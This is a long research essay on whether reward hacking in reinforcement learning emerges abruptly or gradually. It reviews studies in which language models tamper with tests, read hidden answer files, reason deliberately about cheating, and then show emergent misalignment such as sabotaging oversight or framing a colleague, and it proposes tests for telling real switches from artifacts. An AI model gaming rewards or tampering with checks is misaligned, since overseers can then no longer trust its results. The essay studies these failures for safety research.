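Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. In the two-policy example, the pair is unhackable while q is below 0.8, because both rewards rank honest work higher. Above 0.8, the proxy ranks the exploit higher, so the pair is hackable. The policy has become better at the exploit while the scoring rule has stayed the same, so a proxy that was safe for a weaker system can become unsafe without anyone editing it.

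Their definition makes no assumption about the path that training takes, partly because they think reinforcement learning is too unpredictable to rule out sudden gains in proxy reward that come with a qualitative change in behavior. They give the example of a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel, which worked so well that it broke the simulator.

Skalse and colleagues also write that reward hacking can occur suddenly, but this is weaker evidence than it may appear. They base the claim on plots in two earlier papers, one by Pan and colleagues, and their own figure of a collapsing true reward is an illustration, not data. Their theorems establish when two rewards can conflict but don't establish how fast a policy moves from one side of the conflict to the other.

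In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the best policy can change abruptly. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random.

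A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. The lists of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the best policy is the point farthest in the direction set by the weights, which is normally a corner. A slight change to the proxy tilts that direction, but the same corner usually stays farthest. At a critical angle another corner becomes the farthest, and the best policy "snaps to a different endpoint", as Karwowski and colleagues put it. In the simplest case, the two-policy example, the solid is a line with honest work at one end and the exploit at the other.

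During a single training run on a fixed proxy, however, the same geometry produces a sharp bend in the true reward, not a jump. Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. The path consists of straight segments. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly similar directions, both rise along the first segment. When the path hits a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, and from then on the true reward may fall. The true reward is also a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate along each segment, and its slope against distance traveled changes only at the turns.

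So the best policy can jump even when the training curve is continuous. The jump appears when we compare fully trained policies on either side of the critical angle, or at skill levels on either side of a crossing. Within one run, the policy has to pass through intermediate policies to get from one to the other.

To see how often the true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated small random environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them. This gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes drops of any size and doesn't measure how abrupt they were. It also doesn't estimate how often hacking happens in practice, because designers don't choose their proxies at random.

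They also derived a rule for stopping training in time. Along the path of steepest ascent, the proxy reward rises less with each further unit of distance. If the designers can put an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop once the gain per unit of distance falls below a level that depends on that angle. This makes sense in the two-policy example, where the exploit earns 0.81 and honest work 0.80, because switching completely to the exploit changes every rollout for a gain of 0.01.

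The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops training before any true reward within the angle limit could start to fall, even though most of those rewards would have kept rising. It also fails if the designers are wrong about the angle, which is likely with a new exploit.

### Why reward-model curves stay smooth

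Gao and colleagues saw nothing like this snap when they trained language models against reward models. The formula in the first section describes picking the best of *n* answers. For reinforcement learning, they fitted

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where *d* is again the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-*n*. Beyond the peak it falls at a rate of β times the logarithm of d over the peak distance, so the decline starts from zero and steepens gradually. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

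Plotting against *d* does not seem to hide a sudden drop. Without a penalty, the divergence in these runs grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and a plot against training time should look about as smooth.

Gao and colleagues' account of the decline explains why it is smooth. Part of the gap between proxy and true reward comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

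An answer can be too long by any amount, whereas the two-policy example has no intermediate behavior. Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility of phase changes, which might come from models that can actively manipulate the proxy, unlike theirs. Their curves are good evidence that optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a sharp transition, but much weaker evidence about tasks with a separate exploit that works every time.

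Even this smooth setting had one apparent threshold. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons between answers, and above that number they all improved with more data. Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts their other findings, so it may be specific to the set-up.

Later studies have mostly kept the smooth curve but changed what determines its scale. *Direct alignment* methods train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, replacing the true reward with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

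Aouad and colleagues worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy can move a divergence of at most K from its starting point, and its designers have M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

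σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Until K reaches the logarithm of the effective amount of data, the limit grows as √K, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Moving further brings no additional gain and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The point at which optimization becomes excessive therefore shifts slowly outward as designers collect more data.

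The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, smaller reward models as proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes the two, but growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The limit levels off rather than collapsing, and the fits cover only the peaks, so we can't infer from either how steeply the true reward falls afterwards.

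### From accidental to deliberate exploits

If a policy really switches strategies, late exploits should differ from early ones in kind as well as number. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that this has happened across generations of models. Older systems found exploits by trial and error, its author writes, while newer language models often reason about how the evaluation works and then exploit it in several steps. The author expects difficult hacks to become more frequent once a model crosses the capability threshold they require. The post supports this with striking examples but has no measurements on either side of a threshold.

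EleutherAI has a small amount of data on the same shift within one model. The group searched the written reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Most early exploits lacked these words and looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce exploitative code. Later ones looked deliberate. The last two columns below multiply the overall exploit rates by the share of each kind, which assumes that the searched exploits were typical.

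| Checkpoint | Exploits searched | Share with no such words | Implied rate without the words | Implied rate with the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 0.28% | 0.17% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 1.1% | 5.5% |

Between checkpoints 15 and 44, exploits without the words became about four times as common, while exploits with them became more than thirty times as common. This is decent evidence of a change in kind, which happened because one type grew faster than the other. The words also appeared earlier, with the median position of the first one moving from 74% to 41% of the way through the reasoning. The checkpoint 6 figures are based on only four exploits, so they are very weak evidence.

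A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether an exploit is deliberate. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained models with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the penalty, models learned to hack while their reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem. A word search would have classed those hacks as accidental. They haven't run the comparison with enough seeds to be sure the penalty was the cause. EleutherAI's shift may also be specific to fine-tuning.

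### Whether hacking spreads to unrelated behavior

A model that has changed more deeply should also behave differently on tests unrelated to the tasks it hacked. This would be hard to explain as a measurement artifact, because a flaw in the scoring of coding tasks can't alter a model's answers to questions about, for example, its attitude to human oversight. Researchers call harmful behavior that spreads this way from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

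MacDiarmid and colleagues reported such a spread in models that learned to hack coding tasks Anthropic uses in real training. They told the models about the exploits beforehand, either in the prompt or through invented documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) describes the hacking models as strongly and consistently misaligned on every evaluation, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

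*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder result of the same kind in a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family. The model learned to tamper with tests during reinforcement learning and was hacking about 80% of the time by the end. Its score on a measure of sabotaging oversight rose, while the score of a comparison model that hardly ever hacked fell.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on hard programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to do so anyway in most runs. When the models knew of the loopholes only from invented documents, two of the four learned to hack.

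The spread was much less consistent than the hacking. Among models trained on documents alone, the highest average misalignment score was 12.8%, and five-sixths of that came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. That model did so 65% of the time, while a second seed of the same model did so 39% of the time. Rates on the other three tests ranged from 2.5% to 5.5%. The published averages match the sum of the four test rates divided by six, the number of tests in the original set, so an average over only the four tests would be 50% higher.

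Two further results make it less clear that learning to hack changes a model's character. Reading the invented documents raised the misalignment scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, so part of the change preceded the hacking. The scores also depended on the judge, which under its original instructions sometimes counted garbled text as strategic reasoning. Reinforcement learning can garble a model's text, so a misalignment score could rise just because the writing got worse. Golechha and colleagues replaced the judge with a stricter one to avoid this.

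Their data provide little evidence about whether misalignment rises at the same moment as hacking. They tested one run at every checkpoint, but they tested the others only before training and just after hacking peaked, which isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no spread. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, without telling them about the exploits in advance. Both models came to hack often, and GPT-OSS often said in its reasoning that it would cheat. However, both scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six evaluations, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

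Fine-tuning on examples of insecure code produced broad misalignment in both models, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to encourage it partway through training by adding a prompt that called reward hacking a clear sign of a misaligned model. The hacking rate dipped briefly and recovered, and the scores on other tests didn't change.

They suggest that the models learned a set of exploits and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward. The models hacked unfamiliar tasks that resembled the training tasks, but on other unfamiliar tasks they often tried one idea and gave up. Roth and colleagues' results on finished models are also consistent with this. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, read a planted solution in 56% of runs but never tampered with an opponent's instructions.

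Yudelson and Ivanov list several possible reasons for the difference from the earlier results, including the variety of their tasks, too little training, and the absence of invented documents that might teach a model to associate hacking with a malicious character. Together, the experiments make it likely that a policy can switch to exploits without changing much else. A jump in hacking may therefore be real even if the model's other behavior stays the same. Where hacking does spread to other behavior, the text the model was trained on beforehand may be a large part of the reason.

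The variety of loopholes could also affect how sharp the switch looks. If every task needs its own exploit, each task has its own crossing point and the average across tasks declines gradually. An exploit that works on every task could take over many of them at about the same time. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models eventually found one that did. It wasn't the dominant exploit when training ended, though the researchers think it might have become dominant in a longer run.

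### Hacking again after hacking once

In the two-policy example, the exploit's share depends only on the current rewards. Roth and colleagues found a case where past behavior also matters. They had language models play series of ten Wordle games. The models had a memory of the earlier games in the series, and a hidden file contained the answer. Three models hacked in this setting, and each played 20 series. The models often needed several games to find the file. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again, and Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive".

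A high repeat rate alone wouldn't show that one hack leads to another. If a model hacked in every game of 8 series and in no game of the other 12, its overall hacking rate would be 40% and its rate after a previous hack 100%, without any change during a series. The late first hacks count against this explanation. A model that hacked each game with a constant probability of 90% would get through the first three games without hacking in only one series in a thousand, so the tendency to hack must have risen within many of the series.

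The most likely reason is that the model had learned where the answer was. Finding the file takes exploration, but rereading it takes almost none, so the exploit becomes more attractive than solving the puzzle. This crossing is like the one at q = 0.8, but it happens within the model's memory of a conversation, without training. Roth and colleagues did not vary the memory separately, so they can't rule out that a record of past cheating also makes a model more willing to cheat. Two other models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked in this setting.

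A model can also relearn hacking more easily than it first learned it. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw a model learn to hack, collapse to near-zero reward, and then learn to hack again more robustly. They can't explain this but suspect it may be a quirk of the training method. The model that Beigi and colleagues retrained on the true reward also returned to hacking much faster than it had first learned to, though perhaps only because some hacking had survived the retraining.

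## Tests that separate a real switch from an artifact

A sharp curve can come from a cutoff in the scoring, from sparse measurements, from a rare exploit that spreads quickly, or from a different policy becoming the best one for the proxy. Eight tests help tell these causes apart. Some need only saved rollouts and others need new training runs, and each can produce at least one misleading result.

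The accounts overlap, because a new kind of behavior still has to spread through the policy after it becomes the better choice. The tests can detect whether the exploit earned more than honest work all along. If it did, hacking was growing from the first step, and that growth would be measurable with enough rollouts. Otherwise, the exploit stays rare until it starts to earn more than honest work, so early hacking rates are of little use for predicting later ones.

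| Test | Artifact of scoring or sampling | Fast continuous growth | Real switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same rollouts with a continuous metric | The collapse becomes a gradual decline | Still steep | Still steep |
| Add checkpoints or model sizes inside the gap | Intermediate values fill the gap | Intermediate values follow an S-shaped curve | Across sizes, the drop stays between two neighbors |
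| Train many seeds | One cluster, once each seed is well measured | Two clusters at a given step, which merge with longer training | Two clusters near the crossing, which can persist |
| Use larger models or longer runs | The width depends on the scoring rule or the spacing | The width in steps stays similar while the onset moves | The change narrows as training finds the best policy more exactly |
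| Reverse the conditions | The curve retraces its path | The return lags, but less if conditions change slowly | The return lags even under slow change, if the policy gets stuck |
| Mix the weights from before and after | The finer score changes gradually | The hacking rate rises smoothly and the proxy reward doesn't dip | The proxy reward may dip between the two policies |
| Compare independent measures | Only the thresholded score jumps | Measures of the exploit rise together | Several measures change at the same point |
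| Forecast from earlier data | The trend in a finer score predicts the drop | The early hacking rate predicts the onset | Early hacking rates fail, but comparing the rewards of the two behaviors may work |

### Rescoring and order parameters

Rescoring saved rollouts with a finer measure takes the least compute of these tests, and the dispute over emergent abilities showed how it can expose an artifact. If the collapse stays steep, a real change is more likely, but it could still be growth rather than a switch.

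The average true reward alone can mislead. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, every rollout may now score 0.4, or half may still score 0.8 while the rest score 0. Plotting the individual scores shows which happened.

Physicists describe changes of state with an order parameter, a single quantity that takes clearly different values in the two states, as the density of water does when it boils. The hacking rate can serve as an order parameter for a policy, but only if someone already knows the exploit. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from physics that works without that knowledge. The method compares the text a model produces on either side of each point in a series, such as a series of checkpoints, and treats peaks in the difference as candidate transitions.

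One of their distances is the total variation,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for each possible text x. No rule that labels texts one by one can give two checkpoints hacking rates that differ by more than this distance. If a plot shows a 50-point jump between checkpoints whose outputs are only 0.1 apart, sampling noise or inconsistent labeling must account for at least 40 points of it. A large distance proves much less. Long texts differ in many harmless ways, so their distance tends toward 1 even when the hacking rate hasn't moved.

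A peak can come from a single outlying checkpoint, as Arnold and colleagues found in the Pythia family of language models. With checkpoints 1,000 training epochs apart, responses to short prompts changed sharply near epochs 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. They compared the checkpoints on either side of each change and confirmed that the output had returned almost to what it was before. Someone who had saved only the outlier and the checkpoint before it would have reported a lasting change. Averaging six checkpoints on each side made the outliers disappear.

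Another peak appeared when a number in the prompt went from 2020 to 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer writes smaller numbers as one token and larger ones as two. The method also gave a peak when the researchers raised the randomness of a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency. Words in that model don't influence each other, and Arnold and colleagues call the change a crossover, meaning a smooth passage from one regime to another. A peak marks where the output changes fastest, so it is a useful place to look for a jump but doesn't prove there is one.

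### Filling the gap and repeating the run

Adding checkpoints distinguishes a gradual rise from a jump. As checkpoints get closer together, a gradual rise produces smaller differences between neighboring checkpoints, while a true jump would keep its full size. In the invented run from earlier sections, where the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.1 per step, two checkpoints around the onset differ by about 24 percentage points when they are ten steps apart, 12 points when they are five steps apart, and 2.5 points when they are one step apart.

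Arnold and colleagues' preferred distance makes a smooth change easier to tell from a sudden one. When the change is smooth and the checkpoints are close together, the distance shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap cuts the distance to about a quarter. Checkpoints can't be less than one training update apart. If the whole change happens in one update, repeating the run at a lower learning rate can show whether it spreads out over several.

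Each added model size is also trained from a new seed, and differences between seeds were enough to produce jumps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, so adding sizes also requires the seed test. Deng and colleagues trained ten seeds for each set-up they tried to forecast, which is a reasonable minimum. If 30% of seeds lead to hacking, there is a 17% chance that none of five seeds will, but only a 3% chance with ten.

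Two clusters can also appear without a switch. Suppose onsets vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 36 steps, as estimated earlier for a typical set-up. If each run takes 44 steps to climb from 10% to 90% hacking, nearly half the runs will be somewhere on the climb at the median onset. If each climb takes three steps, as under plain policy gradient, only about 3% will be. The other runs will sit near 0% or 100% and look like two kinds of policy, although they all follow the same smooth equation at different times. Training every run for longer shows whether this has happened, since clusters that reflect only timing will merge.

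Another test is to search deliberately for a second stable outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a different solution that fit the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, which is mild evidence against two separate solutions in that task, though a limited search can miss one.

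In physics, a true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a crossover stays broad. The analogous test for a policy is whether the change narrows with larger models or longer training, but the result is easy to misread. Under plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.1% and one that starts at 0.01% both take about three steps to climb from 10% to 90%, but the second begins its climb ten times later. On a plot scaled to the length of the run, the rarer exploit's climb looks ten times sharper even though it is no faster. The test therefore has to measure width in steps or units of skill, not as a share of the run.

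### Reversing the conditions

If two policies are each stable, a system can stay in one after conditions start to favor the other. It then switches at one point as conditions change and switches back at a different point when they reverse. Physicists call this hysteresis. In their review of earlier work, Hong and Hong describe a theoretical model of "grokking" that shows hysteresis. In grokking, a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data.

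A delay on the way back can also come from slow learning. Take the example in which honest work earns a proxy reward of 0.8 and the exploit earns q. Let q rise by v at every step, let the exploit's log-odds change by q − 0.8 per step, and let random exploration keep each behavior above 0.1% of rollouts. The exploit then reaches half of the rollouts when q exceeds 0.8 by

√(2 · 6.9 · v).

When q changes at a rate of v = 0.0001, the policy switches at q = 0.837 on the way up and at 0.763 on the way down. Changing q four times more slowly moves the switches to 0.819 and 0.781, which cuts the gap by about half, so the apparent hysteresis depends at least partly on how fast q changes. If a gap remains as q changes more and more slowly, both policies are probably stable in that range of q.

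Leftover hacking can also look like memory, which may have happened when Beigi and colleagues' retrained model quickly returned to hacking. Its hacking rate climbed from 3% to 25% in 22 steps. Under the growth law for group-normalized rewards, that implies the original 164-step climb began at about 0.09%. This is a believable starting rate for an exploit, so the 3% that survived is enough to explain the fast return.

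*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal test on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Every 25 steps they sampled 400 answers to eight harmless questions, and a language model judged how aligned and coherent each answer was.

The first results looked like extreme hysteresis, in large part because the model was responding to the length of the answers. Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase, vanished within about 40 examples of safe advice, and did not come back when the risky advice returned. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. A reversal has to change only the condition under test,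 which is difficult when the condition is a dataset.

### Mixing the weights from before and after

Two checkpoints of the same network can be averaged. With θ₀ for the weights before the change and θ₁ for the weights after it, a researcher can build the policies

(1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁

for values of t between 0 and 1 and run each of them. If the hacking rate rises smoothly along this line and the proxy reward never dips, the two policies are connected by a continuous series of workable ones. That fits growth. If the policies in the middle do badly at both behaviors, the network probably has to reorganize to get from one to the other.

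Both checkpoints should come from one training run. Networks trained from different seeds can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights then gives a network that performs badly, so a dip in proxy reward between seeds is little evidence of a real switch. Even within one run, a dip on the straight line between checkpoints doesn't rule out a curved path without one, which researchers can search for by adjusting the intermediate weights to keep the proxy reward high. The hacking rate can also look abrupt along a smooth path, because a steady rise in log-odds gives an S-shaped rate. Plotting the log-odds avoids mistaking this curve for a switch.

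A smooth path also shows only that intermediate policies exist. The training run may have jumped over them.

### Whether separate measures move together

A cutoff in one score can't cause a jump in another score that has no cutoff, so if both jump at the same point in training, that is evidence against an artifact. Hong and Hong use this argument for their small Shakespeare model, in which average word length, the counts of correct and incorrect words, and two statistics of the word distribution all shifted at about the same point. But these measures all come from the same generated text, and all of them would change once the model started producing whole words. Their agreement supports a real change in the text, but it is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

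Rao and colleagues tracked both the model's behavior and the direction in which fine-tuning moved the added weights, two measures that could more easily give different results. Their statistic for direction is −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they turn back on themselves. It spiked near step 200 in the first phase, as they expected from earlier work, but not in the later phases, and it did not consistently track misalignment across training. A sharp turn in the weights is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the model does.

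In a real change, different behaviors can also shift at different times. *Emergent Misalignment* scored a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint and found that, on medical data, hallucination (inventing false facts) spiked early and malicious behavior followed. A test that required both to rise together would have rejected a real change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the choice of questions, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviors. It also warns that fine-tuning can make a model less capable, so a wrong answer may reflect lost knowledge rather than a changed disposition.

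For reward hacking, this means choosing the measures in advance and including at least one measure of behavior that the exploit doesn't directly produce. MacDiarmid and colleagues' sabotage tests measure such behavior, although other models learned to hack without their results on those tests changing.

### Forecasts recorded before training

Forecasting is the hardest test to pass by accident, provided that the researchers write the forecast down first. Lyu and colleagues did this for a policy trained against judges that accept some empty answers. They predicted which kind of empty answer the policy would exploit first, using a quantity they call exposure:

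exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is how often the starting policy produces that kind of answer, and a is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. An answer that makes up 2.13% of 256 responses and that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3.

The untrained policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on examples that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and rotated the rates so that a kind the judge often accepted wasn't always the common one. They then did 36 main training runs with seven judges, and an exploit took hold in 12. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often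 in only 2.

Ten more runs tested predictions made beforehand. In four, the researchers blocked one kind of answer by rule, as an engineer might patch a loophole, and exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of them. In the other six, they planted only two kinds of answer, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure predicted correctly in all six.

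They also forecast the timing. Fitted to the main runs, the onset step t and the exposure x follow

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x.

Doubling exposure roughly halves the time to onset. This is close to the inverse relation in the plain policy gradient law, which GRPO should follow while an exploit appears less than once per group. Lyu and colleagues used groups of 8, and their winning exploits mostly started at a few percent, which is below that rate.

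All nine correctly named exploits began inside the forecast's 90% window, but the windows are wide. For an exposure of 3.3, the forecast was step 82, with a window from 44 to 153, and the exploit began at step 60. In all six runs with two planted answers, the exploit began early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the forecast step. Six unbiased forecasts would all miss on the same side only about 3% of the time, so the formula's forecasts are probably too late for those set-ups.

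These results favor continuous growth over a sudden switch for the first exploit. They can't test for a switch in which an exploit starts to earn reward only once the policy is skilled enough, because the judge accepted these answers at the same rate throughout. One finding does resemble such a switch. In three of the six runs with two planted answers, the other answer eventually overtook the first exploit, in one case 130 steps later, because the judge accepted it more often, although its exposure before training had been low. Once the first exploit filled most of each group, its reward was no longer above the group average, so only an answer with a higher acceptance rate could still become more common. A forecast from the starting policy alone did not predict this, but comparing the two acceptance rates would have suggested it.

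The set-up also limits how far the result generalizes. The policy was small, the kinds of empty answer were known in advance, and seeded examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Exploits became common only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned reward. The evaluations were too sparse to show how steeply exploitation rose in each case.

### A claim of perfect early warning

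Another kind of forecast looks for signs of instability in the curve itself. When a system's current state is about to become unstable, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the autocorrelation. Ecologists and climate scientists use this effect, called critical slowing down, as a warning of collapse.

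The idea makes sense for one of the three accounts. In the example where honest work earns 0.8, a small burst of hacking under natural gradient decays at a rate of 0.8 − q. It takes 5 units of training time to shrink by about two-thirds at q = 0.6, and 50 units at q = 0.78. So a policy near a real switch should recover slowly. If an exploit already earns more reward than honest work, the policy has no stable honest state to leave, and bursts of hacking grow from the beginning.

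*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), an unreviewed personal research report, claims to have used autocorrelation to predict hacking with 100% precision and 700 to 2,800 steps of warning. Chauhan compared four ways of supervising a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems at five levels of difficulty, removed the trend from each hacking rate, and raised an alarm when the autocorrelation in a sliding window passed 0.7.

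The claim probably rests on very few cases. Four kinds of supervision at five levels each make 20 curves, and hacking began in 8 of them within 10,000 steps. The post doesn't give the number of runs behind the warning table, but its figures fit one run per curve. Supervision on final answers alone has a recall of 0.33, which would be one warning for three onsets. The other three kinds have a recall of 1, which would be five warnings for five onsets. Together, that would make six correct warnings and no false ones, including none on the 12 curves where hacking didn't begin. These results are compatible with a true precision as low as 54% and a false-alarm rate as high as about a quarter.

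The method's misses matter more than its precision. It missed two of the three onsets under final-answer supervision, which is the ordinary case and had the most hacking. The only warning plotted for that case is at the fourth difficulty level. If that was the one onset the method caught, it missed the onset at the hardest level, where hacking began earliest and reached 50.6%.

Chauhan says the reward variance measurements came from 50 steps of real training with one seed, but doesn't explain how the 10,000-step hacking curves were produced. Chauhan also doesn't give the length of the sliding window, define onset, or say whether the 0.7 cutoff was fixed before the results were seen. In a separate experiment in the same post, true accuracy began to fall near step 1,500 under all eight kinds of supervision tested, which seems hard to reconcile with hacking onsets between steps 1,100 and 8,000.

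Work in other fields gives reasons for caution about early warning signals, even with a careful set-up. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) simulated simple growth and decay curves that contain no critical transition. Many of them, including logistic growth with constant noise, showed rising variance and autocorrelation. A hacking rate also grows logistically under natural gradient, so an exploit that spreads smoothly could produce the same false signals. Removing the trend eliminated every false signal in their simulations. Chauhan removed the trend, but the result depends on how well the detrending method fits the steep part of the curve.

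Smoothing can produce a false warning of a transition. Averaging independent noise over w neighboring steps gives it a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − 1/w. With four steps that is 0.75, which is above Chauhan's cutoff even though no transition is coming.

Missed warnings are just as possible. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a loose cutoff gave warnings up to 16 days ahead but produced more than 50% false positives. A stricter cutoff reduced false positives to about 10% but caught at most 65% of the real collapses. Perfect precision on a handful of curves in a new field is more likely to come from luck or tuning than from a better method.

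One result in Chauhan's post bears on whether collapses are real. In a setting with three seeds, one seed fell from 81% accuracy to 0%. The reported average of 37.0% and spread of 26.2 points are consistent with the other two seeds both ending near 55%. If the numbers are right, seeds in the same set-up ended with very different accuracies, which the final average doesn't show.

### A protocol for the highway merge

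The 2022 on-ramp experiment is a good place to apply these tests because new runs would take little compute. Pan and colleagues labeled 23 policies for this task, 7 of them problematic, and gave each one 5 rollouts of 270 steps. Since the true reward is continuous, an apparent jump could still come from sparsely sampled model sizes, too few rollouts, variation between random seeds, or a real change of strategy.

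The test should track how long each controlled car waits on the ramp and whether it ever merges. The distance between action probabilities would be a weaker measure. On this task, Pan and colleagues' average Jensen–Shannon distance from a trusted policy ranked only 59 of the 112 pairs of good and bad policies correctly, which is close to guessing. Their best published detector ranked 80 correctly.

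1. **Rerun the saved policies.** With 5 rollouts, a policy that blocks the ramp 45% of the time has a 5% chance of never being caught. With 300 rollouts, the smallest detectable rate falls to 1%. That takes 81,000 simulated steps per policy, or about 1.9 million for all 23, less than a fifth of one training run of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues used. If waiting times creep up steadily with network size, the sudden drop was mostly noise and spacing. If cars in small networks merge promptly and cars in large ones never merge, the change in strategy is real, though the size at which it happens may still be luck.

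2. **Train ten seeds at the two sizes on either side of the drop.** This needs 20 runs, or 200 million steps. If some seeds merge and some block at both sizes, the 2022 drop was at least partly luck. If all ten merge at the smaller size and all ten block at the larger one, the true share of blocking seeds is probably below 26% at the first and above 74% at the second, so network size matters.

3. **Add four sizes inside the gap, with ten seeds each.** A share of blocking seeds that rises gradually from size to size would mean that a larger network only makes blocking more likely. A share that goes from almost none to almost all between two neighbors, in a gap this narrow, would be the best evidence yet for a threshold in size. Policies that delay merging by intermediate amounts would count against two separate strategies.

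4. **Save 50 checkpoints in each new run and give each 100 rollouts.** This adds about a seventh to the cost. A blocking rate that climbs through 3%, 10% and 30% within a run supports continuous growth, and its log-odds show which growth law fits. For a few runs that end up blocking, average the weights of a checkpoint from before the climb with those of the final one. Networks of different sizes can't be mixed in this way, so the test applies only within a run. Longer training of the runs that still merge would show whether they were just late.

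5. **Vary the traffic and then reverse it.** Blocking pays only when enough cars are on the highway, so the number of highway cars can move the task across the crossing while the network stays the same. Run one merging policy and one blocking policy, both frozen, at each traffic level, and record the level at which their average speeds cross. Then keep training a policy while traffic rises past that level and falls again, at two different rates of change. A real switch in the best policy predicts a change near the recorded level in both directions. A gap between the two directions that shrinks when traffic changes more slowly comes from slow learning, and one that doesn't shrink suggests that the policy gets stuck.

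6. **Forecast the larger networks from the smaller ones.** Before training the four added sizes, fit the waiting times and blocking rates of the sizes below the gap, and write down what they imply for the next ones. With 300 rollouts for each of ten seeds, a blocking rate of 0.1% would be visible if all the seeds shared it. If the forecast works, the drop had a warning that five rollouts were too few to show. If the smaller networks never block and the forecast fails, Pan and colleagues were right that extrapolating the trend would not have caught it.
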